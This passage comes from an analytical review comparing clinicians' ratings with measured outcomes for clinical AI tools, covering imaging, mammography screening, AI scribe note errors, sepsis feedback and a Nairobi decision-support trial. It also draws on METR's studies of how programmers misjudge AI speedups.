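Other departments have reported large savings. In *Automated MRI system for clinically significant prostate cancer detection*, a different prostate tool was associated with a 32% reduction in radiology workload over 1,978 consecutive examinations. *Effects of artificial intelligence implementation on efficiency in medical imaging* (Wenderott, Krups and colleagues, 2024) reviews 48 studies of AI in routine imaging. Of the 33 studies that measured time, 22 found a reduction. But only 12 studies were similar enough to combine, and none of the three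 separate analyses that pooled them showed a significant effect.

Many of these times are weaker evidence than they look. Seventeen studies did not explain how they obtained them, and some had asked the clinicians. One study relied on self-reports to find a 30% fall in the time needed to outline organs and tumours for radiotherapy, from 40 minutes to 28. A time saving reported in a review may therefore be a survey result. Wenderott and colleagues also rated 40 of the 45 non-randomised studies as having a serious or critical risk of bias.

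Faster reading may also come with more false positives. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, AI shortened the average reading from 179 seconds to 136. Inexperienced readers found 100% of aneurysms with AI and 69% without it. But the share of healthy patients they correctly cleared fell from 81% to 66%, a change that could be due to chance (P = .20).

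### Mammography: counted decisions and fewer readings

The best evidence of measured gains comes from breast cancer screening. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) analysed the examinations of 461,818 women in Germany, where two radiologists read each mammogram independently. For each examination, the radiologists chose whether to use an AI-supported viewer made by Vara, a company that employs some of the researchers. After adjustment for who read the images and how suspicious the AI rated them, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the viewer and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They did not recall more women for further tests with the viewer.

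The viewer also recorded changed decisions. If a radiologist judged a mammogram unsuspicious but the AI classified it as highly suspicious, the viewer showed an alert prompting the radiologist to look again. Radiologists saw 2,233 of these alerts and accepted 1,077, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. The second radiologist might have caught some of these cancers without the alert, but unlike usefulness ratings, the counts show how often the AI's advice changed a decision and how often the change led to a cancer diagnosis.

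The German evidence on time is much weaker. Radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on mammograms that the AI had tagged as normal and 67 seconds on the others. Clearly normal images are probably quicker to read with or without a tag, so the 43% difference is not a measure of time saved by AI. Eisemann and colleagues could not measure reading times in the control group.

MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden, measured the work saved more directly. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* describes how the trial's AI gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists would read it. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that reading workload fell by 44%, while radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the group without AI. A screening programme in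 Denmark cut its reading workload by 33.5%.

The Swedish programme measured these savings by counting readings, so they don't depend on anyone's impression of speed. It needed fewer readings because it changed its rule about who reads which images. The time saved may be less than 44%, because the readings it dropped were of low-risk images, which take less time. A programme that installed the same software but kept two radiologists on every mammogram would not save any readings.

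## Rated quality, audited errors and patient outcomes

A breast screening programme can count the cancers it finds, but most AI tools have no comparable measure, so hospitals often assess them only by minutes saved or users' opinions of quality. Researchers have measured more than this for AI-drafted notes, feedback on sepsis care in San Diego and decision support in Nairobi. In San Diego and Nairobi, clinicians' records of the care they gave improved, but researchers detected no benefit to patients.

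### Favourable ratings and serious errors in drafted notes

In Hawaii, regular users of an AI scribe saved less than four minutes a day after hours. Clinicians there also rated 494 drafted notes. Harvey and colleagues report that 428 (86.6%) scored 4 or 5 out of 5 for accuracy, although their breakdown of the answers adds up to 418 (84.6%). Clinicians were about as positive about thoroughness and tone.

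UC Davis Health, a Californian health system, gave its scribe users a checklist of errors instead. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) report in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* that 31 volunteer physicians produced 7,545 notes with a scribe in July and August 2024 and checked 356 of the drafts. They looked for omissions, hallucinations (content the AI had invented), bias, and real information from the visit that the AI had got wrong or attributed to the wrong person. They rated each error from 0 to 5 for the harm it could do if left uncorrected.

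| Type of error | Notes affected | Notes where the error scored 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 64 (18.0%) | 7 |
| Hallucination | 41 (11.5%) | 9 |
| Wrong or misattributed information | 33 (9.3%) | 5 |
| Bias | 4 (1.1%) | 2 |

Some notes had more than one serious error, so the last column covers 19 notes, or 5.3% of those checked. One draft told a patient to start aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the plan. Another wrongly stated that the patient had diabetes. If the checked notes were typical, about 400 of the 7,545 drafts contained a serious error.

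The Hawaii and Davis results are less contradictory than they look. A clinician may reasonably rate a draft with 30 correct sentences and one invented diagnosis 4 out of 5 for accuracy, but would have to report a hallucination on a checklist. In Hawaii, only 200 of the 494 notes received the top score for accuracy, so many of the other 294 may have contained errors.

Averages can hide serious errors in the same way. Taylor and colleagues also calculated a quality score out of 4, deducting 0.2 points for each level of an error's severity. The median score was 4.0. A note with a false diagnosis of diabetes, which has a severity of 4, loses 0.8 points and still scores 3.2.

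### Users checking their own notes

In the Davis check, physicians reviewed drafts of their own visits, written by a tool they had volunteered to use, so it was not an independent audit. They also had to rely on memory. Half of them did the check more than 3.9 hours after the visit, and a quarter more than 21 hours after. A physician who has forgotten that the patient mentioned losing weight will not notice that the note leaves it out. Maxim Topaz, a Columbia University researcher, warns in a Federal Practitioner article carried by The Hospitalist that omissions are harder to spot than inventions because the rest of the note still reads coherently.

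Davis asked each physician to check 20 notes, but the median was 11 notes, and filling in the form took a median of 38 seconds. Physicians in the middle of a clinic are unlikely to have checked each draft line by line.

Neither hospital used a reference standard, an agreed record of what happened, to check the notes against. The maker of the scribe used in Hawaii keeps recordings for 30 days, so a comparison would have been possible there. Taylor and colleagues recommend that future studies have several reviewers compare notes with transcripts.

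Researchers at the Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals for American veterans, took more care over independence. UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) summarises their study, which Ashok Reddy and colleagues published in the *Annals of Internal Medicine*. They recorded five simulated primary care visits with actors as patients. Eleven AI scribes and 18 clinicians wrote notes from the recordings, and 30 raters scored the notes without knowing whether a clinician or an AI scribe had written them.

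The clinicians' notes scored higher for all five visits. The gap was largest in the visit for back pain, where the clinicians averaged 43.8 out of 50 and the scribes 20.3. HealthDay (2026) reports that, across the five visits, the scribes fell furthest behind on thoroughness, by 1.23 points on a five-point scale. This fits the Davis finding that omissions were the most common error.

These were hard tests for a scribe. Two of the visits included accented speech, one had background noise, and in another the speakers wore masks. The clinicians also wrote from a recording, with no patient waiting. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes*, a blinded comparison of notes from 97 real visits, found a much smaller gap. Physicians' notes averaged 4.25 out of 5 and AI notes 4.20. The reviewers preferred the AI note more often (47% to 39%), although the AI notes were more prone to hallucination.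 An independent reviewer's overall preference can therefore hide errors, as a user's can.

An outside reviewer also can't detect every omission. If a doctor notices a rash but doesn't mention it aloud, the rash will be missing from both the recording and the draft note, so only the doctor can tell that the note is incomplete.

Both studies of clinicians' and AI notes compared drafts, but patients are affected by the note the clinician signs. At Davis, the scribe's maker supplied editing figures for 960 notes. Physicians changed a median of 9% of the words and left 14.9% of the notes untouched. If serious errors were as common in untouched notes as in the rest, about 60 of the 7,545 notes would have entered patients' records unedited with a serious error. The true number is probably lower, since physicians who check a draft and find it correct have no reason to edit it. But a low editing rate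 could also mean that physicians aren't checking. Taylor Anderson, a clinical informatics fellow, told Federal Practitioner that there was no current research on the quality of AI notes after editing.

Asking users whether they have ever seen an error is no substitute for counting errors. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, 47% of the staff surveyed reported noticing at least one hallucination, such as an invented medication or allergy. A doctor who saw one hallucination in 200 notes counts the same in that figure as a doctor who saw 50.

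### Sepsis in San Diego: better compliance, no detected effect on deaths

Wang and Wang cite a trial in two San Diego emergency departments as an example of a process that improved without a detected benefit to patients. In *Medical Record Abstraction for Quality Improvement in Sepsis Care Using Artificial Intelligence*, Boussina, Allison and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 66 physicians to one of two kinds of feedback on how well they had followed the treatment bundle for severe sepsis.

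In the intervention group, a language model checked the record of every eligible patient at discharge. The physician then received an email with either congratulations or the reasons the case had failed, and sometimes a phone call from the head of the sepsis programme. Physicians in the control group received feedback only if their case was among the 20 a month that the health system reports to the government, and that feedback usually came three to four months later.

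| Outcome | Usual feedback | AI-supported feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Complied with the bundle | 82 of 117 (70.1%) | 145 of 175 (82.9%) |
| Missed the fluid step | 16 of 121 (13.2%) | 3 of 180 (1.7%) |
| Received the full volume of fluid | 38 of 57 (66.7%) | 54 of 73 (74.0%) |
| Admitted to intensive care | 25 of 121 (20.7%) | 36 of 180 (20.0%) |
| Died within 30 days | 13 of 121 (10.7%) | 25 of 180 (13.9%) |

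Most of the gain came from the fluid step, which requires 30 ml of fluid per kilogram of body weight. A physician can give less and still comply by documenting a reason, such as heart failure. The share of patients who received the full volume rose by only seven percentage points, which could easily be chance (P = .36). Boussina and colleagues acknowledge that some of the improvement may come from better documentation of exemptions, with no change in treatment. The improvement still matters to the hospital because the measure affects its payments from Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people.

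### Undetected or absent?

Statistical power is the chance that a trial will detect a real effect. It is lower when the effect is small, the trial has few patients, or few of them have the outcome. Boussina and colleagues calculated that 300 patients would give them an 80% chance of detecting a rise in compliance from 65% to 80%. They did not design the trial to detect a difference in deaths.

Detecting a change in deaths takes a much larger trial because the number of deaths varies by chance. Among 150 patients with a 12% risk of dying, 18 would be expected to die, but chance typically moves the count by about four in either direction. If better care reduced the risk to 10%, the expected number would fall by three, less than the usual random variation.

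For the conventional 80% power and .05 threshold, a standard approximation gives the number of patients needed in each group, where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates being compared:

patients per group = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

| Change to detect | Patients needed in total |
|---|---|
| Compliance rises from 65% to 80% | about 270 |
| Deaths fall from 12% to 10% | about 7,700 |
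| Deaths fall from 12% to 11.5% | about 130,000 |

With its 301 patients, the San Diego trial had only about an 8% chance of detecting a fall in deaths from 12% to 10%.

The last row is probably the most realistic. The feedback produced about 13 more compliant cases per 100 patients, and only those patients could benefit. If following the bundle lowered a patient's risk of death by four percentage points, which would be a very good result, the overall death rate would fall by 0.13 × 4, or about half a percentage point.

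The trial's estimate of the effect on deaths is very imprecise. The odds ratio for death was 1.34, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 2.77. Given the control group's mortality of 10.7%, that interval is compatible with a mortality of about 7% to 25% in the intervention group, which could mean a useful benefit, no effect or serious harm.

There are also reasons to think there was no effect on deaths to detect. Boussina and colleagues cite a systematic review that found no moderate- or high-quality evidence linking compliance with this bundle to better survival. If the extra compliance was mostly documentation, patients had little to gain from it. A larger trial could detect a small benefit only if the bundle does save lives.

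### AI Consult in Nairobi: fewer errors and enthusiastic users

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in Nairobi. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised one-year internship. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the record as the officer fills it in. A green tick means no concerns, a yellow bell offers optional advice, and a red alert stays on the screen until the officer acknowledges it. The officer makes all the decisions.

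Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied the introduction of AI Consult between 30 January and 18 April 2025. Penda randomly chose half the clinicians at each of 15 clinics to have access. After some departures, 57 clinicians had AI Consult and 49 did not. The two groups handled 20,589 and 18,990 visits respectively, a total of 39,579, although the abstract gives 39,849.

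OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis and reporting. Ten of the 18 authors work for Penda and seven for OpenAI. OpenAI also selected the 108 physicians who judged the errors, 29 of them from Kenya. These physicians did not know which visits had involved AI Consult or that the study was about an AI tool.

They reviewed a random sample of 5,666 visits and scored each on a five-point scale for history-taking, investigations, diagnosis and treatment. A score of 1 or 2 counted as a clinically meaningful error. The table covers the main study period, which began in March. Its error rates are calculated from the published relative reductions and the number of visits needed to prevent one error.

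| Type of error | Visits without AI Consult | Visits with AI Consult | Relative reduction (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 28% | 19% | 31.8% (21.9 to 40.5) |
| Investigations | 35% | 31% | 10.3% (1.0 to 18.8) |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16.0% (6.9 to 24.2) |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 12.7% (6.8 to 18.3) |

Clinicians' ratings were consistent with this. All 36 who answered the survey said that AI Consult improved the quality of their care, and 75% called the effect substantial. The Net Promoter Score was 78. But 21 of the 57 users did not answer, and their answers could have put the score for the whole group anywhere from 12 to 86.

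The ratings were right about the direction of the effect, but they didn't show how many errors remained. The reviewing physicians judged that about half the visits with AI Consult still had a treatment error.

Clinicians' ratings were also a poor guide to whether they acted on the advice. In the first month, clinicians with AI Consult left red alerts unresolved almost as often as the control group, for whom the software logged alerts without showing them. The estimated reduction in treatment errors was only 4.3%, which could easily be chance. Penda then appointed champions at each clinic, coached clinicians and showed them how they compared with their colleagues. The share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell to 20%, against 40% in the control group, and the reduction in treatment errors reached 12.7%. Yet the share of individual responses that clinicians rated thumbs-down stayed between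 4% and 7% after the first two weeks.

Some of the gain may again come from better documentation. The physicians judged the written record, and clinicians with AI Consult wrote longer notes, a median of about 600 characters against 490 at the end of the study. An officer who asked about allergies but didn't write down the answer would seem to have made an error. The physicians also often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error. Their agreement was between 0.22 and 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Because they didn't know which group a visit came from, their disagreement probably made the effect harder to detect rather than creating it.

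The median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with AI Consult and 13.0 minutes without it, so a clinic that judged the tool only by visit length would have rejected it.

### Patients' outcomes in Nairobi

Penda phones patients eight days after a visit, and about 38% of those in the study responded. Among these respondents, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had AI Consult were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others (P = .23). Reliably detecting a difference that small would take about 24,000 responses in each group by the formula above, but Penda had fewer than 8,000 in each.

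Patients' own reports can also mislead. Patients who received medicines that reviewers judged inappropriate were less likely to seek care elsewhere afterwards (7.9%) than those who received only appropriate ones (12.3%). Korom and colleagues suggest that patients judge their care partly by whether they get the medicine they feel they need. A clinic that prescribed fewer unnecessary antibiotics could therefore look worse on this measure.

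A trial of patients' outcomes began four days after the first study ended. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult. PATH, a global health organisation, sponsored the trial, and three of the first study's authors also worked on it. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, or suffering harm such as a missed diagnosis. Two members of a panel of six Kenyan family physicians judged each reported event without knowing the patient's group, and a third decided if they could not agree.

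Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. Adjusted for clinic and clinical officer, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08, P = .13), which favours AI Consult even though its raw failure rate was slightly higher. The groups were spread unevenly across the clinics, which may explain the reversal. One clinic, for example, had 1,088 patients in the AI Consult group and 401 in the other. If patients there tended to do worse than elsewhere, the raw comparison would be biased against the tool.

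Agweyu and colleagues had planned for a much larger effect, a halving of treatment failure from 2% to 1%. Detecting a fall from 2% to 1.5% would have taken about 32,000 patients, after accounting for the similar results of patients who see the same officer. Hospital admissions and deaths affected 17 patients in the control group and 14 in the AI group, and they estimate that detecting a modest difference in these outcomes could take more than 100,000 patients. They and the others involved in the trial decided not to extend it. Their results make a large benefit unlikely but do not rule out a small one.

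Independent reviewers again found better records: in a sample of 2,000 visits, officers with AI Consult had about 1.7 times the odds of a better rating for diagnosis and for treatment plan. As in San Diego, the improvement in care was less clear, and the trial detected no improvement in antibiotic prescribing or in diagnosing high blood pressure.

The trial may also have understated the tool's effect, because some officers in the control group had probably used AI Consult during the first study, when clinicians learned to avoid mistakes that would trigger a red alert. The trial offered no incentives to use the tool. In a sample of 1,000 red alerts, reviewers rated 92% of the advice as safe and appropriate, but officers followed it fully in only 195 cases and ignored it in 232.

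Even if AI Consult prevents errors in treatment, few of those errors would affect patients' outcomes within two weeks. About 98% of patients in both groups had no treatment failure, although the first study suggests that errors are common at these clinics. Most people who visit a clinic with a cough recover whatever the clinician prescribes. Other errors, such as missing high blood pressure, may not cause harm until years after the trial's follow-up ends.

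## Where the cases agree and differ, and why ratings depart from measurements

The table covers eleven evaluations of clinical AI tools. It gives what clinicians said, what researchers measured and whom they used for comparison.

| Tool and place | Who gave an opinion | What they said | What researchers measured | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR. INFO, Portugal | 28 volunteers | 4.27 out of 5 for saving time | Nothing | None |
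| Scribe, San Francisco | 252 opt-in adopters | 86.5% reported saving time | Time in notes fell from 22.2 to 17.3 minutes per scheduled hour | Same physicians, before |
| Scribe, Hawaii | 79 volunteers | Those reporting 8 or more after-hours hours a week fell from 25 to 6 | Pajama time fell 3.6 minutes a day among 45 high users (not significant) | Same clinicians, before |
| Two scribes, Los Angeles | 238 physicians | Work-life scores rose almost equally with both | Time in notes fell 9.5% with one scribe, 1.7% (not significant) with the other | Randomised control group |
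| Scribe, Wisconsin | 66 clinicians | Burnout score fell 0.44 points | Time in notes fell 22 minutes per 8 scheduled hours | Colleagues still waiting |
| Scribes, five health systems | Nobody | – | Documentation fell 16 minutes per 8 scheduled hours | 6,772 non-adopters |
| Drafted replies, Stanford | 73 clinicians | Task load fell from 61 to 47 out of 100 | Time per reply rose 12 seconds (not significant) | Same clinicians, before |
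| Chart summaries, New York | 22 chosen volunteers | 55% reported saving time | Review time fell 18 seconds a visit (not significant) | Same clinicians, before |
| Dose advice, simulated ICU cases | 86 doctors | 2.2 to 2.6 out of 5 for likely use | Advice shifted fluid doses by 90 ml an hour | Same patients without advice |
| Brain haemorrhage detector, US | 65 radiologists | 10.8% reported reading faster | Nothing that could be matched to the answers | None |
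| AI Consult, Nairobi | 36 of 57 users | All said it improved their care | Treatment errors fell 12.7%, but a later trial detected no fall in treatment failure | Randomised colleagues |

Clinicians were favourable in eight of the ten cases where they were asked for their views. The exceptions were the dose advice and the haemorrhage detector, which give doctors an opinion on a decision they are trained to make themselves. Gong and colleagues describe a similar case in a paediatric emergency department, where an AI warning for sepsis raised the staff's self-rated task load from 43 to 57. Much of the difference in ratings is probably because scribes take over a chore while alerts add one. But AI Consult also gives alerts, and its users liked it.

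Ratings of a general-purpose chatbot can be lukewarm too. In *Clinician Use of a General-Purpose Large Language Model in Hospital Medicine*, the Net Promoter Score (NPS) fell from +20.0 early in the pilot to +11.8 at the end, although the median recommendation score rose from 7.5 to 8.0 out of 10. The second survey had 17 respondents, so the fall in the NPS amounts to less than two people's answers.

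The measured time savings were mostly small and varied a lot. At the five health systems, Rotenstein and colleagues estimated that primary care clinicians saved 26.9 minutes of documentation time per eight scheduled hours, compared with 16.0 minutes for all adopters. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* compared visits with and without a scribe and found that the scribe saved 72.6 seconds per patient, or 28%. In Chicago, Pearlman and colleagues found a median saving of 2.4 minutes of total EHR time per appointment but no drop in after-hours use.

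Clinicians' reports and the logs differ most on after-hours work. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* (Olson, Meeker and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 263 clinicians at six American health systems before and after 30 days with a scribe made by Abridge. The clinicians reported spending 0.9 fewer hours a week writing notes outside clinic hours, or 10.8 minutes per workday. In the logs, after-hours work fell by 3.6 minutes a day in Hawaii and 3.1 minutes per eight scheduled hours at the five systems, and either drop could be due to chance.

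Ratings and measurements seem to agree better when the effect is large. At Akron Children's Hospital in Ohio, logged note time fell by 2.8 minutes per appointment over six months, and self-rated workload and burnout fell too. Gong and colleagues also include a simulation in which seven junior doctors wrote a ward note in 27 seconds with a scribe and 128 seconds without. Almost anyone would notice saving about 100 seconds on a two-minute task, and the doctors' effort ratings fell by 81%.

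The evidence for this pattern is still limited. Gong and colleagues rate the simulation at critical risk of bias, and both examples compare group averages. The San Francisco study compared individuals' ratings with their own logged savings, and even a very large saving made the most favourable answer only somewhat more likely.

### Less effort in the same time

Ratings differ from measurements partly because dissatisfied users stop responding to surveys, hospitals choose keen volunteers, and clinicians expect a benefit and can't be kept from knowing whether they have an AI scribe. But an unbiased clinician could also report a benefit that doesn't appear in the log, because a task can become easier without taking less time.

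Gong and colleagues pooled studies of AI scribes that measured both ratings and time. To put the two on one scale, they used the standardised mean difference (SMD), which divides a change by the standard deviation of people's scores. By convention, an SMD of 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

| Measure | Pooled change (SMD) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Time pressure | −1.46 | −2.81 to −0.11 |
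| Effort | −1.29 | −2.16 to −0.42 |
| Mental demand | −1.29 | −3.64 to 1.07 |
| Documentation time | −0.24 | −1.10 to 0.61 |

Clinicians felt far less rushed, but their documentation time fell only slightly, if at all. Each row rests on just two studies, and all of these studies compared volunteers before and after they got a scribe. Every row includes a study of 100 clinicians at Sutter Health in California. The second study is the six-system survey for the three ratings, and a study of 46 users of a different scribe for documentation time.

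The intervals are wide mainly because there are so few studies. Two studies are too few to establish how much results vary between studies, so Gong and colleagues used a stricter method that multiplies the standard error by 12.71. The usual method treats that variation as known and multiplies by 1.96. It would have given intervals that are far apart, −1.67 to −1.25 for time pressure and −0.37 to −0.11 for documentation time. The stricter method makes them about 6.5 times wider, so they overlap. The pooled figures are therefore consistent with a large difference between felt and measured benefit but do not prove one.

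The SMD also makes time savings look small, because clinicians differ so much in how long they take over notes. In Hawaii, Harvey and colleagues found that time in notes fell from 7.14 to 5.63 minutes per appointment, a 21% reduction. The standard deviation was 3.54 minutes, so the SMD was only about −0.43. Ratings of time pressure fell from 14.6 to 6.1 out of 20, or 58%. Percentages are an imperfect comparison too, since a doctor who rates time pressure at 6 instead of 12 is not necessarily half as rushed. The ratings also came from all 79 clinicians, while the logs covered only the high users. Still, the ratings fell much further than the minutes, whether measured by SMD or percentage.

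The Hawaiian question about time pressure was "How rushed are you?", which is different from asking how long a note takes. Suppose a doctor has four minutes between patients. Without a scribe, the doctor spends them typing quickly, before the details of the last visit fade. With a scribe, the details are already on the screen, and the doctor spends the four minutes checking them. The doctor is less rushed, but the logged time is four minutes in both cases.

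A doctor in this position may well say that the scribe saves time. Adler-Milstein and colleagues suggest in *Subjective and Objective Impacts of Ambulatory AI Scribes* that no longer having to remember the visit could feel like it saves time even when documentation takes as long as before.

This explanation is plausible, but researchers have hardly tested it directly. Checking a draft also takes effort, and none of the 21 studies that Gong and colleagues reviewed measured that effort with a validated questionnaire. None of the scribe studies in the table both timed the writing and checking of the same notes and collected ratings of how tiring each was.

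### Misjudging how a tool affects speed

People are also poor at estimating how long their work takes. Adler-Milstein and colleagues note that researchers have found gaps between resident doctors' perceived and actual working hours. Similar gaps appeared in Canadian physicians' after-hours EHR time and in office workers' software use in the 1990s.

The clearest test of whether people can judge an AI tool's effect on their own speed comes from software development. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) studied 16 programmers working on large projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. Becker and Rush work at METR, which tests the abilities of AI systems. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, that took about two hours each, and the researchers randomly allowed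 or forbade AI tools for each task.

Before starting, the programmers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%).

These programmers generally judged time fairly well. Their forecasts of how long each task would take correlated at about 0.6 with the actual times. After each task, they also reported how long it had taken, and those reports showed a slowdown of 24%, compared with 25% in screen recordings of the same tasks. They misjudged the difference AI had made, which they could estimate only by imagining the same task done the other way.

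Surveys of clinicians usually ask for the same kind of estimate, a comparison of today's notes with those the doctor would have written without the tool. The programmers had the advantage of working both with and without AI for weeks. But their tasks took anywhere from minutes to hours, which would make a 19% difference hard to notice, and visits to a doctor vary in the same way.

Ease may have misled the programmers too. With AI allowed, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and searching for information, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, reviewing the AI's output and doing nothing on screen. Some said the work took less effort, though one noticed no difference. After the study, 69% kept using the AI code editor. Becker and colleagues doubt that misjudged speed alone explains their continued use, and think the programmers got some other value from the tool.

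The slowdown itself is out of date. METR (2026) began a new trial in August 2025 with later tools and 57 programmers, ten of them from the first trial. Tasks took the returning programmers 18% less time with AI (95% confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new ones 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). METR believes the real gain was larger. Some programmers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back tasks they did not want to do by hand. Some participants also ran several AI agents at once and found it hard to say how long each task had taken. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) concludes that recent models speed programmers up materially and that this kind of trial has become unreliable.

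The finding about self-assessment has held up better than the slowdown. METR (2025) had already called "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" the more robust lesson. The new trial doesn't show whether programmers have become better at estimating their speedup.

A later survey gives some reason to doubt it. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers about their use of AI between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of how much AI increased the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times. AI makes some tasks so quick that people do them even though they matter little, which raises speed more than value.

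METR doubts that the gains were as large as respondents reported. Its own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported smaller gains in value than any other group. METR also examined seven respondents who had claimed at least a tenfold increase on two or more questions. It could inspect the published work of two, and judged that both had overstated the gain. Only about 2% of the people it emailed replied, so the respondents may also have been unusually keen.

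Programming differs from medicine, and 16 people is a small sample. A scribe also does a narrower job than a coding assistant, so its effect might be easier to judge. But these studies show that people can use a tool for weeks and honestly report that it saved them time when it actually slowed them down.

### What the logs leave out

A clinician's rating can differ from an EHR log without being wrong, because the log records only activity in the EHR. It omits work on paper, phone calls, conversations with colleagues, and thinking away from the keyboard, such as trying on the drive home to remember what a patient said about an old injury. If a scribe spares the doctor from taking notes by hand or remembering such details, the log won't record the time or effort saved.

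The opposite error is also possible, because the five-second cut-off in Epic's Signal misses much of the time spent reading. The next table gives invented times for one note. The doctor either types the note or reads an AI draft, scrolling once every 15 seconds, and then corrects the draft.

| | Typing the note | Checking a draft |
|---|---|---|
| Typing | 240 s | 60 s |
| Reading | 0 s | 150 s |
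| Real time | 240 s | 210 s |
| Logged time | 240 s | 110 s |

The doctor scrolls ten times while reading, and Signal counts at most five seconds each time, so it records 50 of the 150 seconds. The log shows 130 seconds saved (54%), but the doctor saved only 30 (12.5%). In the log, a careful reader who rarely touches the mouse would appear to save the most time.

Some of the work may also happen in a different program. In the six-system survey, clinicians edited their drafts on Abridge's website, which then sent the finished text to the EHR. Note times taken from the EHR log would not have included that editing.

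Another problem arises when doctors type while the patient is talking. The log counts this as documentation, but the visit would have lasted as long without the typing, so a scribe that takes it over can reduce time in notes without freeing any time. *Ambient scribe in general practice*, which used outside observers to time general practitioners continuously, found results consistent with this. The scribe cut documentation by 42.7 seconds per consultation, but consultations were no shorter. Patients and doctors noticed no improvement in communication either, although doctors in Hawaii said their scribe helped them give patients undivided attention.

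Observers avoid most of the problems with logs, since they can see a doctor reading, talking or writing on paper. But they can't easily follow doctors home to time their evening work, and doctors may work differently when watched.

Logs and stopwatch timings can't distinguish an efficient note from a rushed one. A doctor who signs a draft after 20 seconds may have found it accurate or may not have read it. Wang and Wang describe a study of rehabilitation discharge summaries in which AI cut the median completion time from 23 minutes to 10. Nine of the 11 summaries that the researchers checked for safety contained at least one error that a therapist needed to catch. The time saved is a benefit only if therapists still catch those errors.

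Notes in Hawaii became 7% longer while the time spent on them fell. The log records only the number of characters, so the increase could mean that the scribe recorded useful details that doctors used to leave out, or that doctors stopped trimming their notes.

These flaws weaken the San Francisco result a little. If the log misses part of what a scribe does for each doctor, it will match that doctor's answer less closely, even when the answer is right. But they don't explain why so many ratings are more favourable than the logs. The cut-off problem, at least, would make logged savings too large.

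### Is relief enough?

Researchers who agree on these findings can still disagree about whether a scribe that makes work feel easier, but saves little time, has succeeded.

One view is that the relief doctors feel is itself the benefit, and that only asking them can show it. Doctors are scarce, and those who burn out are more likely to cut their hours or leave. Olson and colleagues found that after 30 days with the scribe, the share of clinicians reporting burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8%, and the share with severe burnout fell from 18.4% to 12.2%. If these changes are real, the number of minutes in the log hardly matters to the clinicians. Adler-Milstein takes a similar view in UCSF's summary of the San Francisco study. METR also defends surveys as a flawed but useful source, because they are cheap and can address questions that no other method can.

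This reasoning is sound, but it depends on good evidence of relief, and much of that evidence is weak. Olson and colleagues had no control group, and only 272 of 451 participants completed both surveys. Abridge distributed the survey at five of the six health systems. In the second round, the questions about writing notes began with the words "With Abridge", which invited clinicians to rate the product.

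Making one task easier may also leave burnout unchanged, because it does not remove the other causes of exhaustion. In Hawaii, ratings of mental demand, time pressure and effort roughly halved, but the number of clinicians reporting burnout fell only from 47 to 40 out of 79 (P = .34). Harvey and colleagues measured burnout coarsely, however, and with 79 people they could have missed a moderate improvement.

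The other view is that a hospital must measure any effect it claims on time, capacity or money. Wang and Wang treat time saved, extra capacity and effects on the budget as separate claims, each needing its own evidence. The five-system study shows that saving time may add little capacity, since clinicians saved 16 minutes of documentation time per eight scheduled hours but their weekly visits rose by only 1.7%.

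Clinicians' own answers about capacity are a weak substitute for counting visits. In the six-system survey, clinicians' agreement that they could fit in an urgent patient rose from 6.2 to 6.7 out of 10, but the average number of patients they thought they could add stayed at 2.2 among the 91 who gave an estimate.

A hospital that dropped every scribe that failed to save measured time could take away a tool that makes the job more bearable, based on a log that omits much of the work. The trials in Los Angeles and Wisconsin found that clinicians with a scribe were less exhausted than colleagues without one. Although those clinicians knew they had a scribe, the trials provide better evidence about exhaustion than a log can.

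Much of the dispute goes away once it is clear which claim a hospital is making.

| Claim | Can ratings support it? | Can logs or counts support it? |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians want to keep the tool | Yes, if those who rarely use it also answer | Partly, by showing who uses it |
| Writing notes is less tiring | Yes, against colleagues without the tool | No |
| Clinicians are less burned out | Yes, against colleagues without the tool | No |
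| Fewer clinicians resign | No | Yes, by counting resignations |
| Notes take less time | No | Yes, with logs or observers |
| Clinicians see more patients | No | Yes, by counting visits |
| The tool pays for itself | No | Yes, from income and full costs |
| Notes are accurate | No | No, this needs a check against the recording |

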